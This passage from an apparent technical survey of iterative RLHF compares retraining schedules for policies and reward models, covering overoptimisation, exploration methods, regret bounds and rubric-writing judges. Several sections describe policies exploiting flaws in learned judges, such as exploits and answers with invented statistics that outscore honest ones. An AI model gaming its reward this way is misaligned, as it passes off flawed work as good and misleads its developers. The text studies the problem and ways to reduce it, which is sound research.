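$$\pi_4(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_4}{\beta}\Big) \quad\text{if it restarts.}$$

Continuing is therefore equivalent to restarting against the mean of all four reward models with a quarter of the KL penalty. Errors in $r_1$ stay in the sum until later reward models outweigh them.

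Take an exploit that the original model uses 1% of the time. The first reward model prefers it to an honest answer by 1 point, and every later one correctly prefers the honest answer, but by only 0.2. With $\beta = 0.2$, the exploit's share at the end of each round would be:

| Round | Restart from the original model | Continue from the last policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 36% |
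| 3 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 7% |

The continuing policy does recover here, but slowly, even though every reward model after the first is right.

Wolf and colleagues got worse results. They compared starting points for the policy while training the reward models on fixed-size samples of the data. Restarted policies improved every round. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

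They attribute this to a loss of *entropy*, meaning that long training had left the policy with little variety in its answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy produces, so if an overoptimised policy almost never gives an honest answer, even a perfect reward model has few to reward.

A policy that continues from round to round also accumulates divergence from the original model. The KL penalty in these runs applied only to divergence from the policy at the start of the current round, so it did not pull the policy back towards the original model. For small changes in a constant direction, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so four equal steps produce about 16 times the divergence of one. The penalty was also weak, subtracting only 0.02 from the reward at a divergence of 200, so the number of training steps probably did more to limit how far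 the policy moved.

Interpolation starts the next round from a weighted average of the policy's weights at the start and end of the last round. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, this steadily improved the average gold score over the rounds, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover. The larger reward models helped interpolation more than they helped restarting, perhaps because the policy overoptimised less with them. Wolf and colleagues think interpolation might eventually match or beat restarting, since a policy that restarts every round can improve only as much as one round of training allows.

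Nie and colleagues train each new version of Meta's chat characters from the original Llama 3.1 checkpoint, but they fine-tune it on high-scoring answers that recent candidate models gave to recent prompts. Some progress therefore carries over through the selected answers instead of through the weights. This may have helped the product recover after the overoptimised version 12, but they also began training less hard against the judge at that point.

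### Why the gap narrows but does not close

With pooled data and restarts, the reward model's average score moved closer to the gold score each round. The policy's gold score also improved, but most methods gained little after the third round.

Averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of scores. They first rescaled each judge's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, since a change of scale does not alter how a judge ranks policies. They then calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

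$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are scores from the reward model, and $b$ and $b'$ are scores from the gold judge. The function $k$ measures how close two scores are, and it equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards zero as they move apart. If the two distributions match, a reward model score and a gold judge score are as close on average as two scores from the same source, and the result is zero.

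Suppose the gold judge gives half the answers +1 and half −1, while the reward model gives a fifth of them +2 and the rest −0.5. Both sets of scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The squared MMD with $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$ is about 0.17, because the reward model gives a small group of answers very high scores.

In each round of the experiment, the discrepancy first fell and then rose again at high KL divergence, most sharply in the first round. The average scores did not show the later rise. This pattern makes sense for a restarted policy, which begins with the original model's answers, moves towards those in the reward model's training data, and then moves past them.

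MMD also has a weakness, because it ignores which answer received which score. If the gold judge's scores are symmetric around zero, a reward model that reverses the sign of every score has an MMD of zero, even though it ranks every pair wrongly. Reward models trained only on the latest batch had a consistently low MMD in the final round, yet their policies scored lower than policies whose reward models were trained on pooled data. Developers should therefore use MMD alongside pairwise accuracy on current samples.

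*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicted that fresh data from repeated rounds would help with *extremal* error, which arises when the policy reaches answers unlike those in the training set, but would not remove *regressional* error, which comes from selecting answers by a noisy score. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average half of any gain in score is noise, even on familiar answers. The gap that remained after four rounds probably contains both kinds of error, since the rising MMD suggests that each policy still moved beyond its reward model's data.

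More rounds might not close the gap either. Repeated retraining provably converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. With their KL coefficient of 0.0001, changing the reward margin between two answers by 0.001 would shift their log-odds under the optimal policy by 10. A stronger KL penalty makes the policy less sensitive, much as a smaller step size steadied the two-answer model.

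### How far the four-round results extend

The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found preliminary evidence that larger policies do not exploit a reward model much more than smaller ones do, which is some reason to trust results from a small policy. The reward model's size is a bigger concern, because doubling it was enough to make ensembles competitive. Hahm and colleagues used a much larger policy, but they tested only pooling with restarts, so their study cannot confirm the ranking of the alternatives.

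The gold judge applied the same standard in every round, but human standards can drift, which could reduce the advantage of pooling. The gold judge also graded the policies, so the experiment could not detect errors that the judge passed on to the reward models. Four rounds are too few to distinguish a slow oscillation from steady progress.

### Reusing a reward model on a new policy

Developers may want to reuse the final reward model to train another policy. This can fail even if the policy trained alongside it did well. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing learned reward models and training new policies against them from random weights.

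In one task, where a simulated robot had to learn to run, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between batches of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training produced better original policies and worse new ones. Their explanation is that a well-trained policy mostly produces comparisons between good attempts, so the reward model learns little about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy has to learn first.

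The effect of longer training did not appear in the small gridworlds. The problem there was that a single reward model sometimes gave high scores to places the original policy had rarely visited, and new policies went to those places. With the mean of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

More recent results suggest that broader data makes reuse safer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a flawed handwritten reward and learns a correction from preferences, pooling every batch of comparisons. Each comparison is between the current policy's behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy, so the data always includes ordinary behaviour. The method worked about as well when the reference policy was random, which suggests that the range of behaviour matters more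 than its quality.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies against the corrected rewards in three simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing a pandemic and regulating blood glucose. The new policies achieved near-optimal results in all three tasks. With much longer training, the pandemic policy improved further but the glucose policy got worse. They therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies that were used to learn the reward.

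Wolf and colleagues' restarts test reward-model reuse in language models. In round four, the reward model trained only on the latest batch, which consisted of the third policy's answers, still successfully trained a fresh copy of the original model. This copy had an easier task than McKinney and colleagues' robots because it could write sensible answers before reinforcement learning began.

Reuse is riskier when the new policy comes from a different base model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested several reward models on an 8-billion-parameter policy with an average benchmark score of 54.1. The best run raised the score above the 60.3 of a similar model trained directly on the preferences. But reward models built from a different base model than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they ranked near the top of the reward-model benchmark. Results also dropped significantly when the reward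 model was trained on different prompts. A short training run on the new policy, graded by an outside measure, is therefore a better test of a reused reward model than its benchmark score.

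## Updating the reward model after every batch of preferences

When people label comparisons in weekly rounds, thousands accumulate before the reward model is updated, and the policy can increasingly exploit a flaw in it in the meantime. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. They also chose more carefully which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000. A simulator supplied all the preferences, so nobody has yet shown the same reduction with human labellers.

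### Four schedules

Every run started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used the same 200,000 training prompts. The simulator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. It scored two answers, used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference in scores into a probability that each would win, and picked the winner at random according to those probabilities, so the lower-scoring answer sometimes won.

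| Scheme | Answers compared | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | Trains once on all the choices | Trains once, against the finished reward model |
| Periodic | Two from the latest finished policy | Restarts every 400 batches and trains on all choices so far | Restarts every 400 batches |
| Online | Two from the current policy, at random | One adjustment per batch of 64 | Two adjustments per batch |
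| Online, guided by uncertainty | The two current answers whose ranking is least certain | As online, plus 100 small networks that estimate uncertainty | As online |

The periodic scheme pools data and restarts the policy, as in the best configuration that Wolf and colleagues found. But it first updates after 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, and until then it is identical to the offline scheme. With rounds of 50 batches, a developer could have refreshed both models six times by the 20,000th label. Asghari and colleagues acknowledge that shorter periods work better, but each restart repeats all the earlier training, which soon takes too much compute.

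One round of the online scheme has four steps.

1. The policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares two of them.
2. The reward model takes one training step on the 64 choices.
3. The updated reward model scores the sixteen answers. The policy trains on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.
4. The policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 new prompts, which get no labels. It trains on the highest against the lowest and the second-highest against the second-lowest.

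The judge is updated before the policy, which was the more stable order in the two-answer model. It trains on each comparison once, so old comparisons affect it only through its weights.

Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than the offline scheme but much worse than the online one. A probable reason is that a reward model can rank answers nobody has labelled. In the online scheme, the policy trains on three pairs ranked this way for every labelled pair.

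### The policy update

For a prompt $X$ and a pair of answers $Y$ and $Y'$, the policy's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p(Y \succ Y'\mid X) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(Y\mid X) \;-\; \beta\sum_{\ell}\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid X,Y_{<\ell})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid X,Y_{<\ell})\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(Y\mid X)$ is the change in weights that makes $Y$ more likely. Its coefficient is $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that $Y$ beats $Y'$. The coefficient is therefore positive if $Y$ is the likely winner and negative if it is the likely loser. For example, if $p$ is 0.9, the coefficient is +0.4, and when the same pair comes up in reverse order, it is −0.4.

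This signal suits a judge that keeps changing. It stays the same when all the judge's scores shift by the same amount, and it stays between −0.5 and 0.5 however far apart the scores drift.

The small positive constant $\epsilon$, called an *affirmative nudge* in the paper, is new. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, for example, the two coefficients above become +0.45 and −0.35.

The last term pulls the policy towards an *anchor*, a moving average of its own past weights:

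$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}, \qquad 0<\eta<1 .$$

At each token position $\ell$, the term penalises the policy for giving low probability to tokens that have high probability under the anchor. Because the anchor follows the policy, the term restrains sudden changes more than slow ones. If the weights move at a constant speed and $\eta$ is 0.99, the anchor stays 99 steps behind, and that distance limits the penalty. With a fixed reference model, the penalty would keep growing as the policy moved further away.

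### The sharp fall and its likely cause

Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while and then made it sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues call this "tanking" and say it was common in earlier online algorithms. Developers can return to a checkpoint saved before the decline, but they lose whatever the policy could have learned from later labels. They can also lower the learning rate, but this only delays the decline and slows learning. Both remedies produced worse policies than the nudge, which prevented the decline without lowering the learning rate.

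The paper does not explain the fall, so what follows is an inference from the formula. The policy trains on each pair in both orders. Leaving out the anchor term, the two updates add up to

$$\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big[\nabla\ln\pi(Y)-\nabla\ln\pi(Y')\big] \;+\; \epsilon\,\big[\nabla\ln\pi(Y)+\nabla\ln\pi(Y')\big].$$

The first part widens the gap between the winner and the loser. It can do this while making both answers less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to text in neither answer.

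Suppose the policy gives a good answer 10% of the time, a mediocre one 80% of the time and nonsense the remaining 10%. One large update raises the good answer's log-odds relative to the nonsense by 1 and lowers the mediocre answer's by 1. The probabilities become 41%, 44% and 15%, so nonsense is now 50% more likely, although no comparison favoured it. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the shifts become +1.25 and −0.75, and the probability of nonsense rises only to 12%.

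With ordinary sampling, the nonsense would sometimes appear in a comparison and lose. But this policy samples each token from its five most likely candidates, so less likely tokens can gain probability without ever facing the reward model. The nudge acts on exactly this weakness. If $M$ is the total probability of the five candidates, the average push from the nudge on a randomly sampled token is proportional to

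$$\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{top five}}\frac{\pi(y)}{M}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y) \;=\; \frac{\nabla M}{M} \;=\; \nabla \ln M .$$

The nudge therefore moves probability back into the five candidates. If the policy sampled from every token, $M$ would always be 1 and the average push would be zero. A constant added to the reward would then only shift the baseline.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on a related problem that supports this explanation. In that work, training on preference pairs lowered the probability of the preferred answers, and adding a term that raised it again avoided the failure.

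The main alternative explanation is overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits faults in the judge. The nudge changes neither the labels nor the reward model's training rule, which is some evidence against a fault in the judge. But it also weakens the push away from low-scoring answers, so it may only slow the policy's exploitation of the judge. A developer could test between the two explanations by logging the total probability of the top five tokens. If that total drops before the win rate does, probability leaking to other tokens is the better explanation.

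### Tenfold savings and a thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues measured success as a win rate, the average probability that the simulator prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting model's on 1,000 held-out prompts. The other three schemes did much better than the offline one. The tenfold saving came from the scheme guided by uncertainty.

The frequency of updates can't explain all of the improvement, because the online schemes also trained on the best and worst of sixteen answers, used extra unlabelled prompts and added the nudge. They needed fewer labels but more computation, since the policy wrote 32 answers for every comparison the simulator made.

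The simulator also graded the finished policies, so the experiment has the same limits as experiments with a gold judge. Human labels would take longer to collect. If people took an hour over each of the 313 batches in 20,000 comparisons, the run would last 13 days.

The paper's larger claim is that a million comparisons would do the work of a billion offline ones, a thousandfold saving. No run came near either number. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

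$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

to the win rates after $n$ comparisons, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each scheme, and extended both curves. The offline curve runs to 5,000 times the number of training prompts they had.

The formula also assumes that both schemes approach a win rate of 100%. But some prompts ask for a one-word answer that the starting model already gets right, and on those a trained policy can hardly do better than a draw. So the real curves must level off below 100%, and the projected saving could change greatly once they do.

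### Why passive sampling misses good answers

Frequent updates correct a reward model's scores much better when they are too high than when they are too low. As in the two-answer model, the policy gives an overrated answer more often, so comparisons soon correct its score. But if the reward model underrates a good answer, the policy stops giving it, and the answer no longer appears in comparisons that could correct its score.

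Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores that answer one point below the alternatives. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the usual KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy for those scores gives the good answer about once in 200,000 samples. If the reward model is trained only on this policy's samples, its error may never be corrected.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this *passive exploration* can fail for a very long time. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward. Their example has one prompt and two answers, and the starting policy rarely gives the better one. With some fixed probability, online DPO stays well short of the best policy for at least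 $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 260 if $\beta$ is 0.02 and 134,000 if it is 0.01. Fresh samples from the current policy don't help because they hardly ever include the better answer.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

The best-performing scheme at Google DeepMind chooses the most informative pair from the sixteen answers. It uses one hundred small networks that share the reward model's main body. Each adds a fixed random network to a trainable one, and all the trainable parts learn from the same choices. Their predictions converge on familiar kinds of answer but still differ on unfamiliar ones because of the random parts. The algorithm calculates the variance of the hundred predicted preferences for every possible pair and sends the pair with the highest variance to the simulator.

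Variance measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how evenly matched the two responses are. If every network predicts a 50% chance that the first response is preferred, the variance is zero. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label will show which half is wrong. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

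Christiano and colleagues had mixed results when they chose clips by the disagreement of three judges. The newer method uses a hundred networks, but they all take their input from one shared network. If that shared network's output doesn't reflect a flaw in an answer, all hundred may be confidently wrong about it.

Choosing pairs by uncertainty wastes fewer labels, but it can only choose among answers the policy has already generated. Sixteen samples would include the once-in-200,000 answer about 0.008% of the time.

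### Optimistic exploration

*Optimistic* methods change what the policy writes by having it act on the most favourable estimate of the rewards that still fits the data. The policy earns a high reward if the estimate is right; otherwise, the resulting labels correct the estimate.

Mei and colleagues build this into the reward model, choosing the $r$ that minimises

$$\ell(r,\mathcal D) - \alpha\max_\pi J(r,\pi).$$

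The first term measures how badly $r$ fits the comparisons $\mathcal D$, and $J(r,\pi)$ is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. Of two reward models that fit equally well, the method selects the one under which some policy can reach a higher score. A reward model could gain this advantage by raising every score equally, so Mei and colleagues require an average score of zero on answers from a fixed *calibration* policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that without such a correction the bonus does not change the resulting policy.

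Xie and colleagues get a similar effect by adding one term to DPO. It lowers the probability of answers drawn from the starting model, which leaves more probability for other answers.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that both methods can choose uninformative comparisons despite their optimism. Mei and colleagues' method draws both answers from the current policy. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1, two others have a reward of 0, and the first comparison doesn't include the best answer. The scores of the other two relative to it are then uncertain, so optimism favours both of them. The method keeps comparing those two with each other, which gives no information about the best answer. With a reward range of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for 11,000 rounds.

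Xie and colleagues instead draw one of the two answers from the starting model, which can make the comparison too easy to win. Suppose two answers score 10 and 8 points above a typical starting answer. The first loses to it about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 3,000, so thousands of labels may not be enough to tell which is better. If the two are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time.

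Li and Yan therefore compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, periodically replace the fixed opponent with the latest trained policy. They also tested the choice of opponent on an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary iterative DPO. After three rounds, the policy trained on pairs of answers from the latest policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the policy trained on pairs with one answer from the starting model.

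Optimism itself has brought small gains on ordinary prompts. In the same study, win rates on held-out prompts were 72.4% for three rounds of iterative DPO, 73.0% for the method of Xie and colleagues, and 73.3% for the new method. Both optimistic methods produced slightly longer answers, which the researchers attribute to the bonus.

The benefit was larger where good answers were rare. *General Exploratory Bonus* describes an experiment with 12,000 mathematics problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two tries. Three versions of its bonus raised the share of test problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts from 56.9% to between 61.9% and 62.8%.

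### What the regret theorems prove

Most theoretical results about these methods bound the *regret*. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the total reward an optimal policy would have earned minus the total the learner did earn. With the KL penalty included, regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big].$$

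If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average policy is not improving. If it grows like $\sqrt T$, the average shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller. Regret growing more slowly than $T$ also rules out endless oscillation or chasing, because a loop that kept returning to bad policies would add a fixed amount of regret each time.

| Result | How the bound grows | Setting |
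|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Regret: $e^{2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{T}$ | Reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and lies between $-C$ and $C$ |
| Xie and colleagues | Shortfall of the best policy found: $e^{2R}/\sqrt{T}$ | General policies, with limits on how much their answers can differ |
| Chen and colleagues | Comparisons needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$: $R^7/\varepsilon^2$ | Preference probability is a weighted sum of fixed features |
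| Li and Yan | Regret: $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ | A finite list of answers and no prompts |

Here $R$ is the range of the true reward, and the table omits logarithms and several other factors. Those factors and the exponentials determine whether a guarantee is useful in practice. For example, with $C = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first bound guarantees an average shortfall below one point on a two-point scale only if $T$ exceeds 26 billion, even with a single feature.

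Chen and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on the reward range. Doubling the range from 5 to 10 multiplies the number of comparisons required by 128 under their bound, and by at least 480 million under the bound of Xie and colleagues. Li and Yan also avoid exponential factors, but their bound grows with the square of the number of possible answers, which is enormous for text.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

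All four theorems assume that labels come from one fixed preference model that follows the Bradley–Terry formula. A change in labelling standards breaks this assumption, and combining labels from people who disagree can break it too. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

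Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, replace the single score with a model that compares two answers directly. They seek a policy that no other policy beats on average, which in this example means giving each answer a third of the time. They still assume a fixed source of preferences. They also note that Bradley–Terry reward models typically agree with labellers only about 70% of the time, which either circular preferences or noisy labels could explain.

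The theorems also assume that the model can represent the true reward, or the best policy for it, exactly. Ackermann and colleagues assume the opposite in their argument for refitting the judge. If they are right, then even after unlimited exploration, improving the judge's accuracy on some answers may reduce it on others.

Finally, the proofs assume that the learner finds the best-fitting model, and the best policy for it, in every round. Xie and colleagues concede that their objective is non-convex, so ordinary training may settle on a worse solution. The Google DeepMind loop takes only one step on the reward model and two on the policy before the next batch arrives, so the theorems don't cover it. No one could have used them to predict the sharp fall, which probably came from how the policy's steps moved probability between answers.

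## Alternating updates for judges that write their own criteria

Some judges combine a *rubric writer*, which reads the prompt and lists weighted criteria, with a *grader*, which scores answers against that list. If the prompt asks for three paragraphs that each contain the word "innovation" twice, the rubric might give 40% of the marks for structure, 40% for the keyword and 20% for content. People can read the list, and a small grader can often check a specific criterion that it could not have written itself. However, written criteria alone don't prevent overoptimisation. Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge used them, and the policy it rewarded still collapsed.

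A training loop with a two-part judge has three components that can change, so the designer has to decide which to update and in what order.

### Why a fixed rubric stops separating answers

A criterion helps the policy learn only while some answers meet it and others don't. If half the policy's answers meet a yes-or-no criterion, all the answers in a group of eight get the same mark less than 1% of the time. This rises to 43% when 90% of answers meet the criterion, and to 85% when 98% do. By then the criterion no longer affects most updates, though it may still be correct.

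In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this during training, as later answers received a narrower range of scores. They distinguish it from two other failures, in which a rubric rewards an exploit or omits a fault that the policy has only recently developed.

Adding a criterion does not always correct the ranking. Suppose an answer with invented statistics scores 0.9 on each of five equally weighted criteria, and an honest answer scores 0.65 on each. A sixth criterion for sourcing, with equal weight, gives the first answer 0 and the honest one 1. The averages become 0.75 and 0.71, so the answer with invented statistics still ranks higher. Deducting 0.5 for invented statistics instead of adding the criterion would put the honest answer ahead, at 0.65 against 0.40. The way a judge combines its criteria may therefore need revising as well as the criteria themselves.

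### Rubric-ARM trains the writer and grader in turn

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train both parts of the judge on recorded preferences. Their method, Rubric-ARM, starts with two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models already trained to imitate synthetic rubrics and verdicts. It then trains them in three rounds, each using a separate part of the preference data.

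1. The writer produces one rubric per prompt, and the method stores it.
2. The grader trains on pairs of answers with the stored rubrics. It earns 1 for choosing the answer that the label prefers, plus a format reward for addressing every criterion before giving its verdict.
3. The grader's weights are then held fixed while the writer trains. A rubric earns 1 if the grader chooses the preferred answer when using it, and 0 otherwise.

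The two models are trained toward the same goal, which makes this loop easier to stabilise than one between a policy and a judge. If each turn found the best possible update on the same data, accuracy could never fall from one turn to the next. Training could still get stuck if the grader ignored the rubric, because every rubric for a prompt would then earn the same expected reward and the writer would learn nothing. The format reward makes this less likely.

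| Judge | Average accuracy on ten benchmarks | With a vote of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 58.9% | not reported |
| Writer and grader fine-tuned separately | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| Alternating, writer first | 72.4% | 74.9% |
| Alternating, grader first | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Training the grader before the writer gave an average advantage of 2.4 points across ten benchmarks, but most of it came from one benchmark of precise instruction-following, where accuracy was 41.9% with the grader trained first and 24.4% with the writer trained first. On the other nine, the advantage averaged only 0.8 points. Voting raised the writer-first judge to 39.4% on the instruction-following benchmark, so its single verdicts there were probably noisy.

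Xu and colleagues did not try updating the writer and grader simultaneously, and they trained policies only after the judge was finished. Three rounds of preference training with the frozen judge raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's score on an instruction-following test from 77.3% to 80.8%. The separately fine-tuned judge brought a similar policy to 79.4%. These results show that alternation can produce a better judge, but not that a judge and policy stay stable when they train together.

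### What the variance theorem proves

Xu and colleagues justify the schedule with a theorem about *gradient variance*, the amount by which an update varies because of random sampling. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the grader chooses correctly with rubric $r$. Let $u_w$ be the gradient that makes the sampled rubric more likely, and $u_g$ the gradient that makes the correct verdict more likely. Because the reward is 1 or 0, each model's estimated gradient is its own $u$ after a correct verdict and zero after a wrong one. The variances are

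$$V_{\text{grader}} = p(1-p)\,\|u_g\|^2 \quad\text{for a fixed rubric,}$$

$$V_{\text{writer}} = \mathbb{E}_r\big[p(1-p)\,\|u_w\|^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r(p\,u_w).$$

The writer has an extra term because its rubrics vary. The theorem concludes that the writer's variance is greater than the grader's average variance, on the assumption that

$$\frac{\|u_w\|}{\|u_g\|} > \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+Cp}}, \qquad C = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_r(p\,u_w)}{\mathbb{E}_r\big[p^2\|u_w\|^2\big]}.$$

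For example, if $p$ is 0.8 and $C$ is 0.5, the writer's gradient has to be at least 58% as long as the grader's. Xu and colleagues consider this requirement mild because both models write texts of similar length.

The assumption does nearly all the work. Subtracting one variance from the other leaves the average of

$$p\,\big[\|u_w\|^2(1-p+Cp) - \|u_g\|^2(1-p)\big],$$

and the assumption is exactly the condition that makes the bracket positive. The theorem also compares two models rather than two schedules. An alternating run still includes the writer's noisy turns, and the theorem has no term for simultaneous updates. Nor does it bound the size of the true gradient or follow the models over several rounds. It therefore proves that one model's updates are noisier than the other's, and says nothing about convergence.

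Two features of the real method weaken even this comparison. First, it stores one rubric per prompt, which removes variation within the grader's turn, but a misleading rubric then misleads the grader at every step of that turn. Second, it trains with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward. If every rubric were equally useful, with $p = 0.8$, subtracting the expected reward would cut the writer's variance from $0.80\,\|u_w\|^2$ to $0.16\,\|u_w\|^2$ under any update schedule.

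A simpler argument for training the grader first is that a more accurate grader gives the writer a clearer signal. With the mean subtracted, the noise in the writer's reward is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the grader's accuracy. Raising the accuracy from 60% to 90% reduces $p(1-p)$ from 0.24 to 0.09.

Convergence is no better established for a policy that trains alongside its rubrics. *RubricEM* (2026) trains a policy together with a growing bank of rubric-based reflections. The paper proves a theorem for a simplified objective and acknowledges that the theorem does not guarantee improvement for the update it uses.

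### EvoLM trains the writer and policy in turn

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) updates the policy and the part of its judge that writes rubrics in the same run. The policy trains for $K$ steps on scores from the current rubrics, then the rubric writer trains for $K$ steps on pairs of the policy's answers, with $K = 50$ by default. One Qwen3-8B model is both the policy and the rubric writer, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model grades the answers.

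The writer sees only the question. If the grader gives the preferred answer a score of $s^+$ and the other answer $s^-$, the rubric earns

$$0.7\,(s^+ - s^-) + 0.3\,f ,$$

where $f$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format. A rubric that separates the answers by 0.8 to 0.3 therefore earns 0.65. An earlier version, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, rewarded the writer only for getting the order right.

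#### Labels that come from the order of writing

No person or program labels the pairs. In the main experiments, the method labels the policy's current answer as better than one it gave 20 to 100 steps earlier, on the assumption that the policy has improved. If the policy has instead developed a bad habit, the newer answers contain that habit more often, and the labels favour the habit.

The log-odds from the two-answer model show how such an error could return. Suppose the share of answers with a bad habit rises from 10% to 30% between two rounds. Among pairs in which only one answer has the habit, the newer answer is the one that has it 79% of the time. In general, a judge fitted to these pairs learns a margin equal to the change in log-odds, $x_t - x_{t-1}$. The policy's next update is then

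$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,(x_t - x_{t-1}),$$

so each change is $\eta$ times the previous one. With $\eta = 0.5$, the habit levels off at 62% of answers. With $\eta = 1$, it reaches 62%, 86% and 96% in the next three rounds. The same rule would amplify a good habit. It gives the policy momentum in whichever direction it was already moving, and nothing in the labels can reverse that direction.

Real rubrics limit this effect because the writer has to express the habit as a criterion that the frozen grader can apply. But vague virtues such as detail or confidence would easily meet that requirement.

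Li, Xin and colleagues also tried two other sources of pairs. In one, the model guesses the question from a good answer, and its answer to the guessed question serves as the worse example. In the other, an answer written with the rubric in view counts as better than one written without it. This is circular, because the rubric is rewarded for favoring an answer it helped to create. Each source alone gave a policy average of 68.6%, compared with 69.3% for the order of writing. Combining all three gave 67.8%.

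Errors can also enter through the answer key. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained writer put 80% of the marks on the answer being 144. That answer is correct, but the same model writes both the key and the answers, so the same mistake could appear in both. The writer's instructions already call for the expected answer on questions of this kind, with a suggested weight of 0.8, although Li, Xin and colleagues present such criteria as something the writer discovered.

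#### Gains over fixed rubrics

| Source of the rubrics | Policy's average on twelve benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 67.5% |
| Writer trained first, then frozen | 68.3% |
| Writer and policy alternate | 69.3% |

The policy trained with alternating updates scored one point higher on average than the policy trained with the frozen writer. The whole gain came from two benchmarks, a coding test where it led by 6.0 points and a chat test where it led by 7.1. On average over the other ten, it was very slightly behind.

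Policies trained with graders of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 69.3%, 66.5%, 67.1% and 69.0%, with no clear trend, so a difference of a point or more may only reflect variation between runs. In another run without the format reward, only 23% of the rubrics were valid by the end, yet the policy scored 69.5%, so better criteria probably don't explain the whole gain.

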